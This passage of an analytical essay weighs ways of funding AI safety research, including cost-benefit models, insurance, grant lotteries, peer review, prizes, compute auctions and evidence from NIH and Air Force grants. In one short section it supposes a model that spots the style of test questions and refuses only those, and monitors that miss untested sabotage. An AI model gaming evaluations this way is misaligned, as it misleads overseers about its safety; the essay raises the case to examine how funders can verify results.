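The condition also understates how effective the spending must be. Jones counts ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost. Spending a year's GDP costs $85,000 per person. At the baseline, it cuts the risk by 0.25 percentage points, half of the 0.5 points that spending could remove. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000. Even the first dollars spent return only about 40 cents each. Counting all ten years of cost removes *T* from the condition and raises the threshold for *ξ* from 0.15 to about 0.81. Jones's baseline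 of 0.5 is below that, so optimal spending at his baseline is zero. His random runs use the same equation, so their average is also too high.

Large budgets can still make sense if the risk is greater. Correcting the cost has the same effect on optimal spending as dividing the risk by ten. The 8.3 per cent of GDP that Jones found for a risk of 0.5 per cent is therefore optimal for a risk of 5 per cent, and the 15.8 per cent he found for a risk of 1 per cent is optimal for a risk of 10 per cent. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. The case for spending on this scale depends on taking those opinions seriously, because the 1 per cent risk that Jones offers as a conservative starting point does not support it.

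Defenders of public funding have a better reply: no government is about to spend 8 per cent of GDP on AI safety. A government needs to know whether its next $10 million is worth spending. If a life is valued at $10 million, the grant breaks even by saving one life on average, which in a country of 70 million people means lowering the probability of extinction by one in 70 million. The first few million dollars in a small field might also do far more good per dollar than Jones assumes, since his formula makes early spending only slightly more productive than later spending. If nobody knows which research works, Arrow's advice to start with a wide variety is a reason to spend something on finding out.

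This reply is persuasive about the stakes, but nobody can tell a grant that lowers the risk by one in 70 million from one that raises it by the same amount. Jones's model estimates how much to spend in total, but not what to spend it on. The value of *ξ* depends on everything the official with £10 million had to guess, such as how good the teams were and whether the work would help safety or capability. If officials choose badly, *ξ* is low and the case for a large budget weakens. So the sceptics' argument about knowledge applies to how much to spend as well as who should choose.

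A government may fund research badly even where the market fails to fund it. Arrow argued that governments or other non-profit bodies should finance research, but he wrote that they would struggle to decide how much to spend and which contracts to award. He also cited another economist's view that governments are biased against risky inventions and centralise too much.

Governments have a version of the companies' problem. A country of 70 million people that pays for safety research counts the benefit to its own population, while some 8 billion other people benefit without paying. If each country waits for another to fund the work, governments will also spend too little.

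### What companies do pay for

Companies pay for some safety without any help because accidents cost them money. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one provider of a language model and several firms that build on it, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the provider, pays for any extra safety training it wants and competes for customers. Accidents cost the firms money, and the provider gains from safety only through the fees it can charge.

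In this model, competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it take customers from its rivals, so part of the agency's gain is its rivals' loss. But competition also reduces the profits that pay for safety, so more competition does not always mean more safety.

The provider, however, can spend too little, because its training helps every agency and it keeps only part of the gain. Suppose it keeps half, the agencies pay flat subscription fees and do some training of their own, and quadrupling the provider's training data only doubles its usefulness. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the provider collects about a quarter as much data as would be best for the industry. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid it to do more, but each negotiates alone.

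The chatbots in this example don't end up less safe, because the agencies make up the difference themselves. But each agency pays for work that the provider could have done once for all of them. The example supports Nelson and Arrow on shared research but counts against the broader claim that competing companies neglect safety.

Tsoy's model is theoretical and covers frequent, fairly small errors that cost the agencies money. It leaves out catastrophic risk, and its main measure of welfare excludes the harm accidents do to consumers. Tsoy also compares fines and subsidies, which a government could use to narrow the provider's shortfall in safety. Without a legal incentive, neither the provider nor the agencies would have much reason to pay to prevent a disaster that would mostly hurt outsiders.

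### Compulsory insurance and a shared research fund

The law could do this by making frontier developers buy insurance. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes compulsory cover for catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude. A specialist insurer would cover a few major developers, ideally as a mutual, owned by the companies it insures. Cover from an insurer owned by a single developer would not meet the requirement. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject but did not fund the research.

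A mutual could fund research that no single member would. If the five developers from the earlier example all belonged to it, and courts held them liable for harm to outsiders, the £4 million test would save the mutual up to £10 million in claims. The mutual would then have good reason to pay for the test and give it to every member. People with money at stake would choose the project, and no official would have to compare interpretability with control. Trout points out that the developers also share a reputation, because an AI accident as notorious as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would damage the whole industry. That gives them another reason to pay for safety together.

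Insurance can also make its customers careless. Arrow observed that fire insurance weakens an owner's reasons to prevent a fire, and that insurers often leave part of the loss with the customer for that reason. An AI insurer could do the same. It could also charge riskier developers more, inspect their precautions and refuse to cover the riskiest. Insurance improves safety only if these measures outweigh the carelessness, and the record in other industries is mixed. Some insurers have funded safety research and enforced safety codes, while others have charged too little to win customers or accepted superficial compliance. A single specialist insurer would not need to cut its prices to beat a rival. But one body owned by the developers would then choose the research, and it might be reluctant to fund work showing that its members' products are too dangerous to insure.

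Officials would still have to decide which harms the insurance must cover and how large a claim it must be able to pay. They would need less detailed knowledge for that than for choosing research projects, but a mistake would affect every developer at once. If the mutual could pay at most £20 billion, it would gain little financially from limiting a £1 trillion disaster to £20 billion. Extinction, the risk in Jones's calculation, would leave nobody to make a claim, so the mutual would save no money by funding research that reduced only that risk.

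## The case for funding rules that leave the choices to others

Under compulsory insurance, the state writes a rule and the insurer decides which research to fund. Governments can spend public money the same way, by setting a budget and a rule and letting better-informed people make the choices. Supporters of this third position accept Arrow's argument that companies pay for too little research, and Hayek's that officials know too little to direct it. Even if both arguments are right, an official could still design a good competition.

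The economists Ricardo Hausmann and Dani Rodrik developed an early version of this view for poor countries. *Economic Development as Self-Discovery* (2003) starts from the fact that nobody knows in advance which goods a country can make profitably. An entrepreneur who tries exporting cut flowers bears the whole loss if the venture fails but shares the profit with imitators if it succeeds, so too few people try. Hausmann and Rodrik want governments to support new ventures of all kinds and drop the ones that fail. In *Doomed to Choose* (2006), they warn that no government can be neutral, because each industry needs different things from the state. For example, a compute programme that offers only large blocks of the newest chips favours research that needs them.

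Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, recommend that science funders use a variety of approaches, accept that many projects will fail and test their own procedures in randomised trials. The UK set up a Metascience Unit in 2024 to do this kind of testing (metascience is the study of how science works and is funded). The unit has £49 million for 2026 to 2030, according to *UK Metascience Unit* by UKRI, the country's main public research funder. Nobody can yet say whether interpretability will succeed, but a funder can find out within a year or two whether a new application procedure wastes less of researchers' time.

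### Lotteries above a quality bar

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the proposals that fall below a quality bar and the funder draws lots among some or all of the rest. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* describes one that the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, ran for high-risk projects. A jury that did not know the applicants' names sorted proposals into "top", "entry in lottery" and "not fundable". The funder still has to know where to set the bar, but it no longer has to rank proposals that reviewers can barely tell apart. Applicants who expect to enter the draw also gain nothing from polishing their proposals further, which limits the wasteful bidding that Tullock described.

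A lottery also changes who applies. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024), in *Designing Scientific Grants*, explain this with a model in which researchers know how good their own projects are. Suppose an application takes £5,000 worth of a researcher's time and the grant is worth £50,000 to the winner. Applying makes sense only if the chance of winning is above 10 per cent. Under careful review, a strong project might have a 50 per cent chance of winning and a weak one 5 per cent, so the researcher with the weak project doesn't apply. If a draw replaces part of the review, the chances might become 40 and 15 per cent. Both researchers would then apply, so reviewers would have more to read and the average proposal would be worse.

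Applications rose after the British Academy began trialling a lottery for small research grants in 2022. They rose disproportionately among Asian and British Asian researchers, which the model doesn't explain. If good researchers had not applied before because they expected reviewers to mark them down, the lottery attracted applicants the funder wanted.

Whether a lottery improves the research depends partly on what applicants do to win. Safety applicants probably put some effort into improving the project and some into making the proposal look better. If the effort improves the project, Carnehl and colleagues favour a firm cut-off, set a little higher than the funder would really accept, because a lottery weakens the incentive to reach it. If the effort only makes the proposal look better, a lottery can help by reducing the reward for it.

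Carnehl and colleagues describe another design that reduces reviewing. Applicants state how good their own projects are, and the funder checks only the highest claim, if it is above an announced bar. If the claim is true, that applicant wins. If no claim reaches the bar, the funder draws lots. Exaggerating is pointless because the funder would catch it. The funder only has to find out what the applicant knows, so the design can work even when nobody knows whether the research will succeed.

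After running its own simulations and trials, the UK Metascience Unit concluded in *A year in metascience (2025)* that the evidence was too weak to call partial lotteries a highly effective tool. That seems fair, since there are theoretical arguments both for and against them.

A rule that looks neutral can also favor some fields by accident. The European Research Council has divided its budget among fields according to how much applicants in each field request. Fields whose reviewers disagree attract more hopeful applicants, so they get more money, which attracts still more applicants. In 2014, the Council changed the rule so that a panel's budget also depended on applications in other broad areas of research. Carnehl and colleagues report that panels with less agreement among reviewers then gained money on average. If the official with £10 million split it between interpretability and control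 according to demand, the agenda whose proposals were harder to judge would tend to get more.

### Applicants who judge one another

Applicants know a lot about their own field, and they all want something from the funder. Merrifield and Saari (2009), in *Telescope Time Without Tears*, proposed using both facts to allot telescope time. Each applicant would rank several rival proposals, and the organisers would merge the rankings into one list. Applicants whose rankings came close to the merged list would earn a better place on it. ALMA, an array of radio telescopes in Chile, later became the first observatory to allot most of its time by applicant review, according to *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022).

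The Volkswagen Foundation tested applicant review of grant proposals by running it alongside an expert panel. Denecke (2025), in *An experiment with Distributed Peer Review*, reports that 323 applicants wrote 1,387 reviews of 140 proposals. The applicants' scores selected ten proposals and the panel selected eleven, but only three were on both lists. The foundation funded all 18, so it is possible to compare how each method's choices turn out.

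The Volkswagen Foundation's *Distributed Peer Review (DPR)* lists "less review effort" among its findings, but this is true only for each reviewer. Denecke's figures add up to 1,763 hours for applicant review and 279 for the panel, so applicant review took more than six times as much effort in total. It also gave most proposals more attention than the panel could have.

The obvious danger is that applicants will mark down their rivals. Denecke reports some evidence of gaming from interviews. Stafford, who helped evaluate the trial, says in a later commentary, *Distributed Peer Review*, that the team could detect no gaming and that reviewers often gave rivals the highest marks. He thinks most acted in good faith and none knew how to score to their own advantage. Applicants may learn how to do so if the method becomes routine.

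Carnehl and colleagues describe a safeguard in which the funder randomly splits the applicants into two groups, gives each group half the money, and has each group judge the other. Nobody can then improve their own chances by marking someone else down, so the funder doesn't have to rely on the applicants' good faith. But if most of the strong proposals land in one group, some of them will lose to weaker ones in the other.

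The UK Metascience Unit found that applicant review was 53 to 65 per cent faster than UKRI's usual process. RoRI's *UK Government boosts investment in metascience* reports that the government will extend the method to every UKRI research council. The time saved is not evidence that the method picks better research, but 84 per cent of the applicants surveyed said the process had expanded their knowledge of the field. Polanyi's puzzle-solvers needed to see each other's work, and applicant review at least shows each team what the others are planning.

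Applicants may still doubt the result. Wonkhe's *Metascience comes of age* reports that 66.2 per cent of those surveyed disagreed strongly or very strongly that the process would give them appropriate reviewers. In AI safety, the reviewer pool might also include a developer's employees, who would then judge a proposal to expose faults in their own product.

Merrifield and Saari's reward for matching the merged list creates a further problem in a young field, because a reviewer who sees promise in an idea that everyone else dismisses would lose places by saying so. The American think tank IFP suggests that agencies try "golden tickets", which let a single reviewer advance a project over the others' objections. That would protect ideas that only one reviewer believes in, which Hayek thought competition was good at testing.

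### Prizes and purchase promises

A funder offering a prize has to define success, but doesn't need to know who will succeed or how. Carnehl and colleagues give the example of the Wolfskehl Prize, announced in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles received it in 1997, after mathematicians had accepted his proof.

With a prize, the funder pays nothing if everyone fails, so competitors have to finance the work themselves. IFP notes that prizes therefore favour teams that can afford the risk, which often already have plenty of resources. In AI, those would usually be frontier developers. Carnehl and colleagues point out that grants, which arrive before the work starts, do more for researchers who are short of money.

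A purchase promise is useful when the goal is a product that many people need. The best-known example is for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to a fund for buying them. Manufacturers that joined had to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and the fund topped up the price they received for early doses to $7. The target was 200 million doses a year, and a manufacturer that promised to supply 10% of that was allotted 10% of the fund.

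Pfizer and GSK each began by promising 30 million doses a year. That was 15 per cent of the target, so each could receive $225 million from the fund. The fund paid an extra $3.50 per dose, so this money covered about 64 million doses, roughly a fifth of the 300 million that each company would supply over ten years. At the maximum price, each company would earn about $1.28 billion, including the $225 million.

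In *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder counted three vaccines and more than 150 million immunised children, and cited an estimate of 700,000 lives saved. Those totals don't show how many lives the purchase promise saved. Pfizer and GSK had already developed their vaccines for rich countries, so the money mainly bought factory capacity and a low price. The case is good evidence that a purchase promise can spread a product that is nearly ready, but weak evidence that it can lead to a new one, which is what safety research would often need.

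### Tax credits

A tax credit lets the company choose even the goal of its research. If a government returned 20 per cent of spending on safety research, a developer that spent £50 million would pay £10 million less tax, and no official would have to read a proposal. Many countries already have a tax credit for research in general, but a credit for safety research would need a legal definition of it.

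Training a model to refuse to help with weapons would surely qualify. Training it to follow instructions more reliably might qualify too, although customers already pay for that. A developer that relabelled £50 million of such work would collect another £10 million without changing the work. An ordinary credit also gives no money to a university or charity that owes no tax.

### Bidding with invented money

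Governments that own computing time could let researchers bid for it without letting the richest win. In 1968, the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland described an auction of this kind for a computer at Harvard. Users received an invented currency called yen, with larger budgets for more important projects, and bid for future hours on the machine. Prices rose and fell with demand, so someone with a small budget could still afford hours that few others wanted. Users got their yen back after their booked time had passed, so nobody had to rush to spend a monthly allowance.

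*Incentive Engineering* (1988) proposed a similar auction inside the computer to decide which program uses the processor next. But Shneidman, Ng and colleagues observed in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* that such projects recur every few years and have not caught on. Most of the evidence that invented money can work comes from allocating food.

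Feeding America is a charity that passes donated food to about 210 regional food banks. Until 2005, it offered each truckload to the food bank at the front of a queue, which had four to six hours to answer. Prendergast (2017) explains in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* that this worked badly because the food banks got about three-quarters of their food from other donors, and headquarters knew little about those donations. Headquarters once offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. A compute funder that doesn't know what machines a laboratory already has could make a similar mistake.

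Prendergast, an economist, helped to design the replacement, in which food banks bid for truckloads with a currency called shares. One food bank director on the design committee told him that he was a socialist and did not believe in markets. The system works as follows:

- Each food bank gets a budget of shares based mainly on the number of poor people in its area. It can save shares but can't exchange them for real money.
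- Food banks submit sealed bids twice a day, and the highest bidder pays what it bid. Bids can be negative, so a food bank can earn shares by collecting food that nobody wants.
- Smaller food banks can borrow shares, split a truckload with others or ask a Feeding America employee to bid for them.
- Each night, the shares spent that day go back to all the food banks, again according to need. If the day's spending was 10,000 shares, a food bank with 1 per cent of the total need gets 100.

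In *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, Prendergast reports that food banks chose very different food from what the queue had given them. Much of the gain came from letting them trade quality against quantity. Food banks with plenty of stock could save for scarce goods such as cereal, while those with little could buy more pounds of cheaper food. He estimates that, for every pound allocated, the better matching added almost as much value as another pound of food would have. That figure comes from an economic model, but the large difference between what food banks chose and what they had been given is good evidence that headquarters had not known what they needed.

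The food supply also rose by roughly 100 million pounds around the time the system began. Works in Progress' *How market design can feed the poor* credits the system with the whole increase, but the timing alone can't establish that. Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) found the auction still running twice a day, twenty years after it began.

### Three laboratories bidding for GPU hours

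A public computing centre might have six blocks of GPU time to allot each week (GPUs are the chips that do most AI work). Three laboratories start with 200 credits each and bid for as many blocks as they want. The six highest bids win, and the winners pay the highest losing bid for each block. The centre then divides the spent credits equally among the three laboratories. In the first week, the interpretability laboratory is running a large experiment while the control laboratory is writing code. In the second week, their situations are reversed.

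| | Interpretability | Control | Evaluation | Price per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 bids | 50, 45, 40, 35 | 10, 5 | 30, 25 | 10 |
| Blocks won | 4 | 0 | 2 | |
| Credits afterwards | 180 | 220 | 200 | |
| Week 2 bids | 20, 15 | 60, 55, 50, 45 | 30, 25 | 20 |
| Blocks won | 0 | 4 | 2 | |
| Credits afterwards | 220 | 180 | 200 | |

If the bids reflect what each block is worth to the laboratory, the auction produces 225 credits of value in the first week and 265 in the second, or 490 in total. Giving each laboratory two blocks a week would produce 370. The auction gets almost a third more value from the same machines, and nobody at the centre has to know which laboratories are busy. The control laboratory also benefits from waiting, because its second-week bids add up to 210 credits, more than it had at the start.

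But the bids show only what a block is worth to the laboratory. Suppose the interpretability team's experiment is mostly meant to make models more capable, and only a tenth of its value serves safety. The fourth block it wins is then worth 3.5 credits of safety. If four-fifths of the value of the control team's work serves safety, the block it bid 10 credits for and lost would have been worth 8. The centre has given the block to the wrong team, even though everyone bid honestly. Feeding America didn't have this problem, because all its food banks exist to feed people in need.

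Feeding America could also set budgets by counting poor people, but safety research has no such measure of need. Giving credits according to the number of researchers would encourage over-hiring, as Krueger's argument implies. If officials set the budgets by judging the research, they would need much of the knowledge that the auction was supposed to make unnecessary. They would need it only when setting budgets, though, and the laboratories could handle weekly changes themselves.

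A newcomer with a good idea would have no credits. The centre could reserve some for newcomers and allot them by lottery among those who meet a quality standard. With only three bidders, it would also have to watch for deals between bidders, which are harder to arrange among 210 food banks.

### When nobody can verify success

Prizes and purchase promises work only if somebody can recognise success. IFP recommends that science agencies fund more competitions like CASP, in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have worked out by experiment but not yet published. The organisers can then check the predictions against the experimental results. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, the AI system that most people credit with solving the problem of predicting protein shapes, demonstrated its accuracy in this competition.

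AI safety has few hidden answers of that kind. A government might offer a prize for a model that refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests in a secret test. A developer could win it with a model that recognises the style of test questions and refuses those, but helps when a user asks for the same thing in ordinary words. A promise to buy monitoring software could reward software that catches the sabotage its testers thought of and misses everything else. Stricter payment rules give developers more reason to satisfy the measure instead of making the system safe.

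Failures are much easier to verify. If a small laboratory can make a developer's monitor miss an attack, a judge can watch it happen. A government could pay a bounty for each new demonstration. That would also ease Arrow's problem that information is hard to sell, because the laboratory would show its proof to a judge who must pay if it works. Unclaimed bounties would not prove that a system is safe, since the attack that matters may be one nobody has tried.

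Supporters also suggest paying for partial results. An interpretability team could receive some of its money for building a tool, more when another team reproduces its findings, and the rest when the tool works on models it has not been tested on. One model that Carnehl and colleagues review covers projects with an intermediate step that the funder can't verify. Under that model, the funder should set a flexible deadline for that step and a firm one for the whole project. Paying in stages puts less money at risk, but the funder still has to define success to recognise the final result.

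Funding people instead of projects avoids most of that definition. IFP cites the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives leading biomedical researchers large grants and lets them choose their own problems. Its investigators have won more than 30 Nobel Prizes since 1978. But the institute selects people who are already outstanding, so some of them would have won anyway.

Repeated grants offer a way to find such people. In a model by Stephen Maurer and Suzanne Scotchmer that Carnehl and colleagues describe, the funder gives a grant to every first-time applicant and renews it only for those who do the work. Researchers could take the money and do nothing, but they would lose all later grants. It is worth their while to work if:

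*λ ≥ r × κ/(v − κ)*

Here *λ* (lambda) is the chance that a researcher has a fundable idea in any later period, *r* is the rate at which they discount the future, *κ* (kappa) is their cost of doing the work, and *v* is the value to them of holding the grant. If *r* is 10 per cent, *v* is £100,000 and *κ* is £60,000, researchers will do the work if *λ* is at least 15 per cent. If the work costs £80,000, *λ* must be at least 40 per cent. Researchers with too low a chance of another fundable idea will take one grant, not do the work, and not return.

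The funder in this model only needs to check whether people did the work, which is far easier than checking whether they made AI safer. The official with £10 million could give £40,000 each to fifty teams and keep the other £8 million for those that do the work. If sixteen do, each can have another £500,000. Some of the first £2 million will go to teams that produce nothing, because the official can't identify them in advance.

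A team that publishes a careful account of why its method failed should count as having fulfilled its grant. Carnehl and colleagues cite research by Gustavo Manso showing that funders who want risky work have to tolerate early failure and reward long-term success. If the official renewed grants only for teams with positive results, the fifty teams would soon learn to propose experiments they already expected to work.

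## Can public funders pick promising safety research?

Lotteries, prizes and renewable grants reduce what officials have to know, but somebody still has to tell good work from bad. Funders in medicine and defence have done this for decades, and researchers have compared some of their choices with later outcomes. The funders first decide whether to name a topic or let applicants choose their own, and then how to rank the proposals they receive.

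### Do better scores predict better research?

The largest body of evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's biggest funder of biomedical research. Panels of scientists score each proposal, and NIH converts the score into a percentile, with 0 as the best and 100 as the worst. It then funds proposals roughly in that order until the money runs out.

In a 2015 study, reprinted with notes in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*, Danielle Li and Leila Agha followed 137,215 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Reviewers might simply favour well-known scientists, who would have published more anyway. So Li and Agha compared applicants whose proposals had gone to the same panel in the same year and who had similar publication records, earlier grants and institutions. A score one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile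 points) was associated with 7 per cent fewer publications, 15 per cent fewer citations and 22 per cent fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1 per cent. The reviewers had apparently seen something in the proposals that wasn't on the applicants' CVs.

Some commentators took this as a vindication of peer review. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and disagreed. They dropped every grant that scored worse than the 20th percentile, because NIH now rarely funds those. Among the remaining 102,740 grants, the score explained about 1 per cent of the variation in citations. If you took one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 334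 produced no citations.

The two results are compatible. The average grant in Li and Agha's data earned 291 citations, but the standard deviation was 574 because a few grants earned far more. A drop of 15 per cent is about 43 citations. Squaring 43/574 gives roughly 0.006, so a predictor of that strength explains well under 1 per cent of the variation. Li and Agha's figures therefore imply the weakness that Fang and colleagues reported, although the scores do contain some real information about the research.

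That small advantage is worth having for an agency that funds thousands of grants a year, but a small fund could not reliably detect it. Suppose a funder makes 60 grants, and 30 of them scored one standard deviation better than the other 30. The better-scored half should receive about 43 more citations per grant, but with groups this small, a gap of 150 in either direction could easily arise by chance. The funder might see the worse-scored half receive more citations and conclude that its reviewers had favored the weaker proposals, even though they had done as well as NIH's.

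One of Li and Agha's minor results is mildly encouraging for officials. About 1 per cent of the grants had scores worse than 50, so NIH staff must have funded them out of order, and these grants did better than their scores suggested. But staff rarely made such exceptions, and presumably only for a strong reason, so this doesn't show that they could have chosen the other 99 per cent.

### Why reviewers disagree

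A good proposal should look good to more than one reviewer. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess the same 25 applications under NIH's procedures. They found no agreement among the reviewers about quality, and the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposal.

The choice of proposals helps to explain this. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, NIH eventually funded all of them, some immediately and others after revision. The reviewers were therefore trying to tell excellent proposals from good ones, the task for which Fang and colleagues found scores least informative. The sample was also small. A signal that explains 1 per cent of the variation, which Li and Agha could detect in 137,215 grants, would be too weak to detect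 in 25.

Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes a member of the team as saying that reviewers were internally consistent but differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score. For example, two reviewers might find the same three faults in a proposal, but one would call it very good and the other mediocre.

Discussion can resolve disagreement within a review panel without bringing separate panels into agreement. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels that had discussed the same proposals was −0.05. An official who watched only one panel would have wrongly concluded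 that experts in general agreed.

Averaging more reviews is a better remedy, though an expensive one. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?*, used data from 412 scientists who had reviewed 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviewers for each. They estimated reliability, which is the share of the variation in average scores that comes from the proposals themselves and not from the reviewers or from chance. A standard formula shows how it grows:

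*R = k × r/(1 + (k − 1) × r)*

Here *R* is the reliability of the average, *k* is the number of reviewers and *r* is the reliability of a single reviewer. Forscher and colleagues put the reliability of three reviewers' average at 0.2, which makes *r* about 0.077. An average of twelve reviewers would then reach 0.5, as Forscher and colleagues also found. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 36 reviewers. A fund with 400 applicants would need 4,800 reviews to reach 0.5 and 14,400 to reach 0.75. A young field such as AI safety may not have enough reviewers who are not also applicants.

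Newer evidence shows more agreement among reviewers. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found moderate reliability, between 0.50 and 0.65. Stable habits, such as one reviewer always being harsh, accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement, so replacing the harsh reviewers would achieve little. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed slightly more than ordinary panel members. Reviewers agree more easily when some of the applications are weak, and the Norwegian data cover applications in general, whereas Pier and Forscher's teams used only proposals that NIH had eventually funded.

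*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed 81 to 82 per cent of the time on whether a poorer application deserved funding, but only 33 to 35 per cent of the time on the top-scoring applications. Reviewers seem reasonably good at identifying applications to reject.

*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework Programme for Research* seems to be an exception, because it reports very high agreement among reviewers of European research fellowships and training grants. It suggests that the high quality of the proposals may partly explain this. But if reviewers gave every proposal 90 out of 100, they would agree perfectly and their scores still wouldn't show which to fund. Agreement between reviewers is a sign of a good selection process only if the proposals differ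 in quality and the scores reflect those differences.

### The proposals that nobody funded

Li and Agha deliberately left out rejected proposals. A grant helps a scientist publish, so comparing funded and rejected applicants would have mixed up the quality of the proposals with the effect of the money. But without the rejected proposals, their data can't show whether NIH turned away better work than it funded. They think it unlikely that NIH does so systematically, because among the grants it funded, those with better scores tended to produce more influential research.

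That is only partly reassuring, because an idea that strikes most reviewers as odd may never be funded, and citation counts for funded projects can't show what it would have achieved. Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2018), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, reviewed 105 papers and concluded that peer review is probably biased against innovative research. Some of the studies they cite found that novel proposals scored lower even after allowing for quality and feasibility.

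Citations are also a weak test of review scores, because the people who cite a paper often belong to the same community as the people who reviewed the proposal. If a whole field is wrong about which questions matter, its reviewers will give low scores to proposals on the right questions, and its authors won't cite the resulting papers. Review scores will then predict citations quite well, and the funder will think the system is working.

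A funder could learn more by funding a few randomly chosen rejected proposals and tracking them alongside the ones it selected. This would cost little compared with a permanent mistake, but some of the money would go to projects its own experts had advised against, which is awkward to defend to a parliament.

### Backing people for longer

Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers agreed more about the investigator than about any other part of a proposal, although reliability with three reviewers was only about 0.3. They suspect that reviewers were counting publications and past grants, which is easy to do consistently. If so, the agreement doesn't show that reviewers had insight, and a funder that relied on it would keep funding people who already had funding.

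A better argument for backing people is that long, flexible funding may change what they attempt. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso tested this in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011) by comparing life scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. The institute funds people for five years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. NIH grants at the time had shorter review cycles and required applicants to specify in advance what they would do.

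The Howard Hughes scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than the comparison group. They also had more papers that flopped, and their work moved towards new topics. Taking more risks would explain both the extra hits and the extra flops, while the institute merely picking better scientists wouldn't explain the flops as easily. But the institute didn't assign its funding at random. Azoulay and his colleagues matched the groups on their records, and the institute may have noticed promise that the records didn't show. Its scientists also had more money, which could account for some of the difference.

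This method is hard to apply to AI safety because it relies on researchers' track records. A funder can pick out a biologist with fifteen years of important papers, but many people who might do good safety research have spent those years doing something else or in school. Small first grants, renewed as in Maurer and Scotchmer's model, would be a reasonable substitute.

### Naming the topic

The best evidence on whether funders should choose topics comes from a US Air Force programme that gives research grants to small companies. Until 2018, the Air Force ran only directed calls, each for a very specific technology, such as a coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. That year it added an open call, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need, and it kept running directed calls alongside it.

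Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, used this overlap to compare the two. (Jason Rathje, one of the four, worked for the Air Force.) Winners probably had better prospects than losers anyway, so simply comparing winners with losers would exaggerate the effect of an award. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the budget determined the score needed to win. Howell and colleagues relied on this cut-off because a company just above it should be very similar to one just below it, so if their outcomes later differ, the award is the likely reason. The main sample contained 2,283 companies that had applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award before. The table gives the effect of winning, in percentage points.

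| Later outcome | Open award | Directed award |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the grant programme | +11.4 | −8.6, not statistically significant |
| Venture capital investment | about +12 | no effect |
| Any patent | +8.9 | negative, weakly significant |
| Highly original patent | +7 | no effect |
| More awards from the same grant programme | no effect | positive, weakly significant |

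The first row matters most to the Air Force, because the military can use a technology from this programme only if it later signs a separate contract. About 17 per cent of the companies in the sample got one, so the 11.4 percentage point increase from open awards is large, though the estimate is imprecise. An open award was worth about $50,000, so the Air Force spent roughly $440,000 in first-stage awards ($50,000 / 0.114) for each extra company that won a contract. Directed awards were three times as large but did not measurably increase a company's chance of winning one.

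Winning a directed award did raise a company's chance of winning more awards from the programme, by about three times the sample average, although this result is only weakly significant. The Defense Department doesn't want companies to make a living from small research grants without ever supplying the military. That outcome would follow from Tullock's argument about bidding, because a company that has learned to write winning applications can use the skill again. The open programme had attracted few regulars by 2020, but it was only two years old and might still attract more.

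The open call also attracted different applicants, who were more likely to be near Silicon Valley or another centre of venture capital and to have investors already. To check whether this explained the open call's better results, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 companies that had applied to a directed call first and an open one later. Among these, winning an open award still raised the chance of a military contract by about 15 percentage points. The researchers also compared directed topics with one another and found that winners produced more and better patents when the topic was less specific. So part of the benefit came from letting companies choose what to propose, though the effect on venture capital may depend more on who applies.

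Openness is also a matter of degree. Howell had earlier found strong benefits from similar grants at the US Department of Energy, which names broad topics such as "Advanced Subsurface Energy Technologies". The Air Force results are evidence against officials specifying a particular product, such as a coating, but much weaker evidence against officials naming a field and leaving the rest to applicants.

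Companies knew about technologies that the Air Force had never heard of, as Hayek would have expected. But the Air Force could recognise a useful product when shown one, and it had the money to buy it. An open call gathers dispersed knowledge about solutions, and the programme worked because the Air Force already understood its own problems fairly well.

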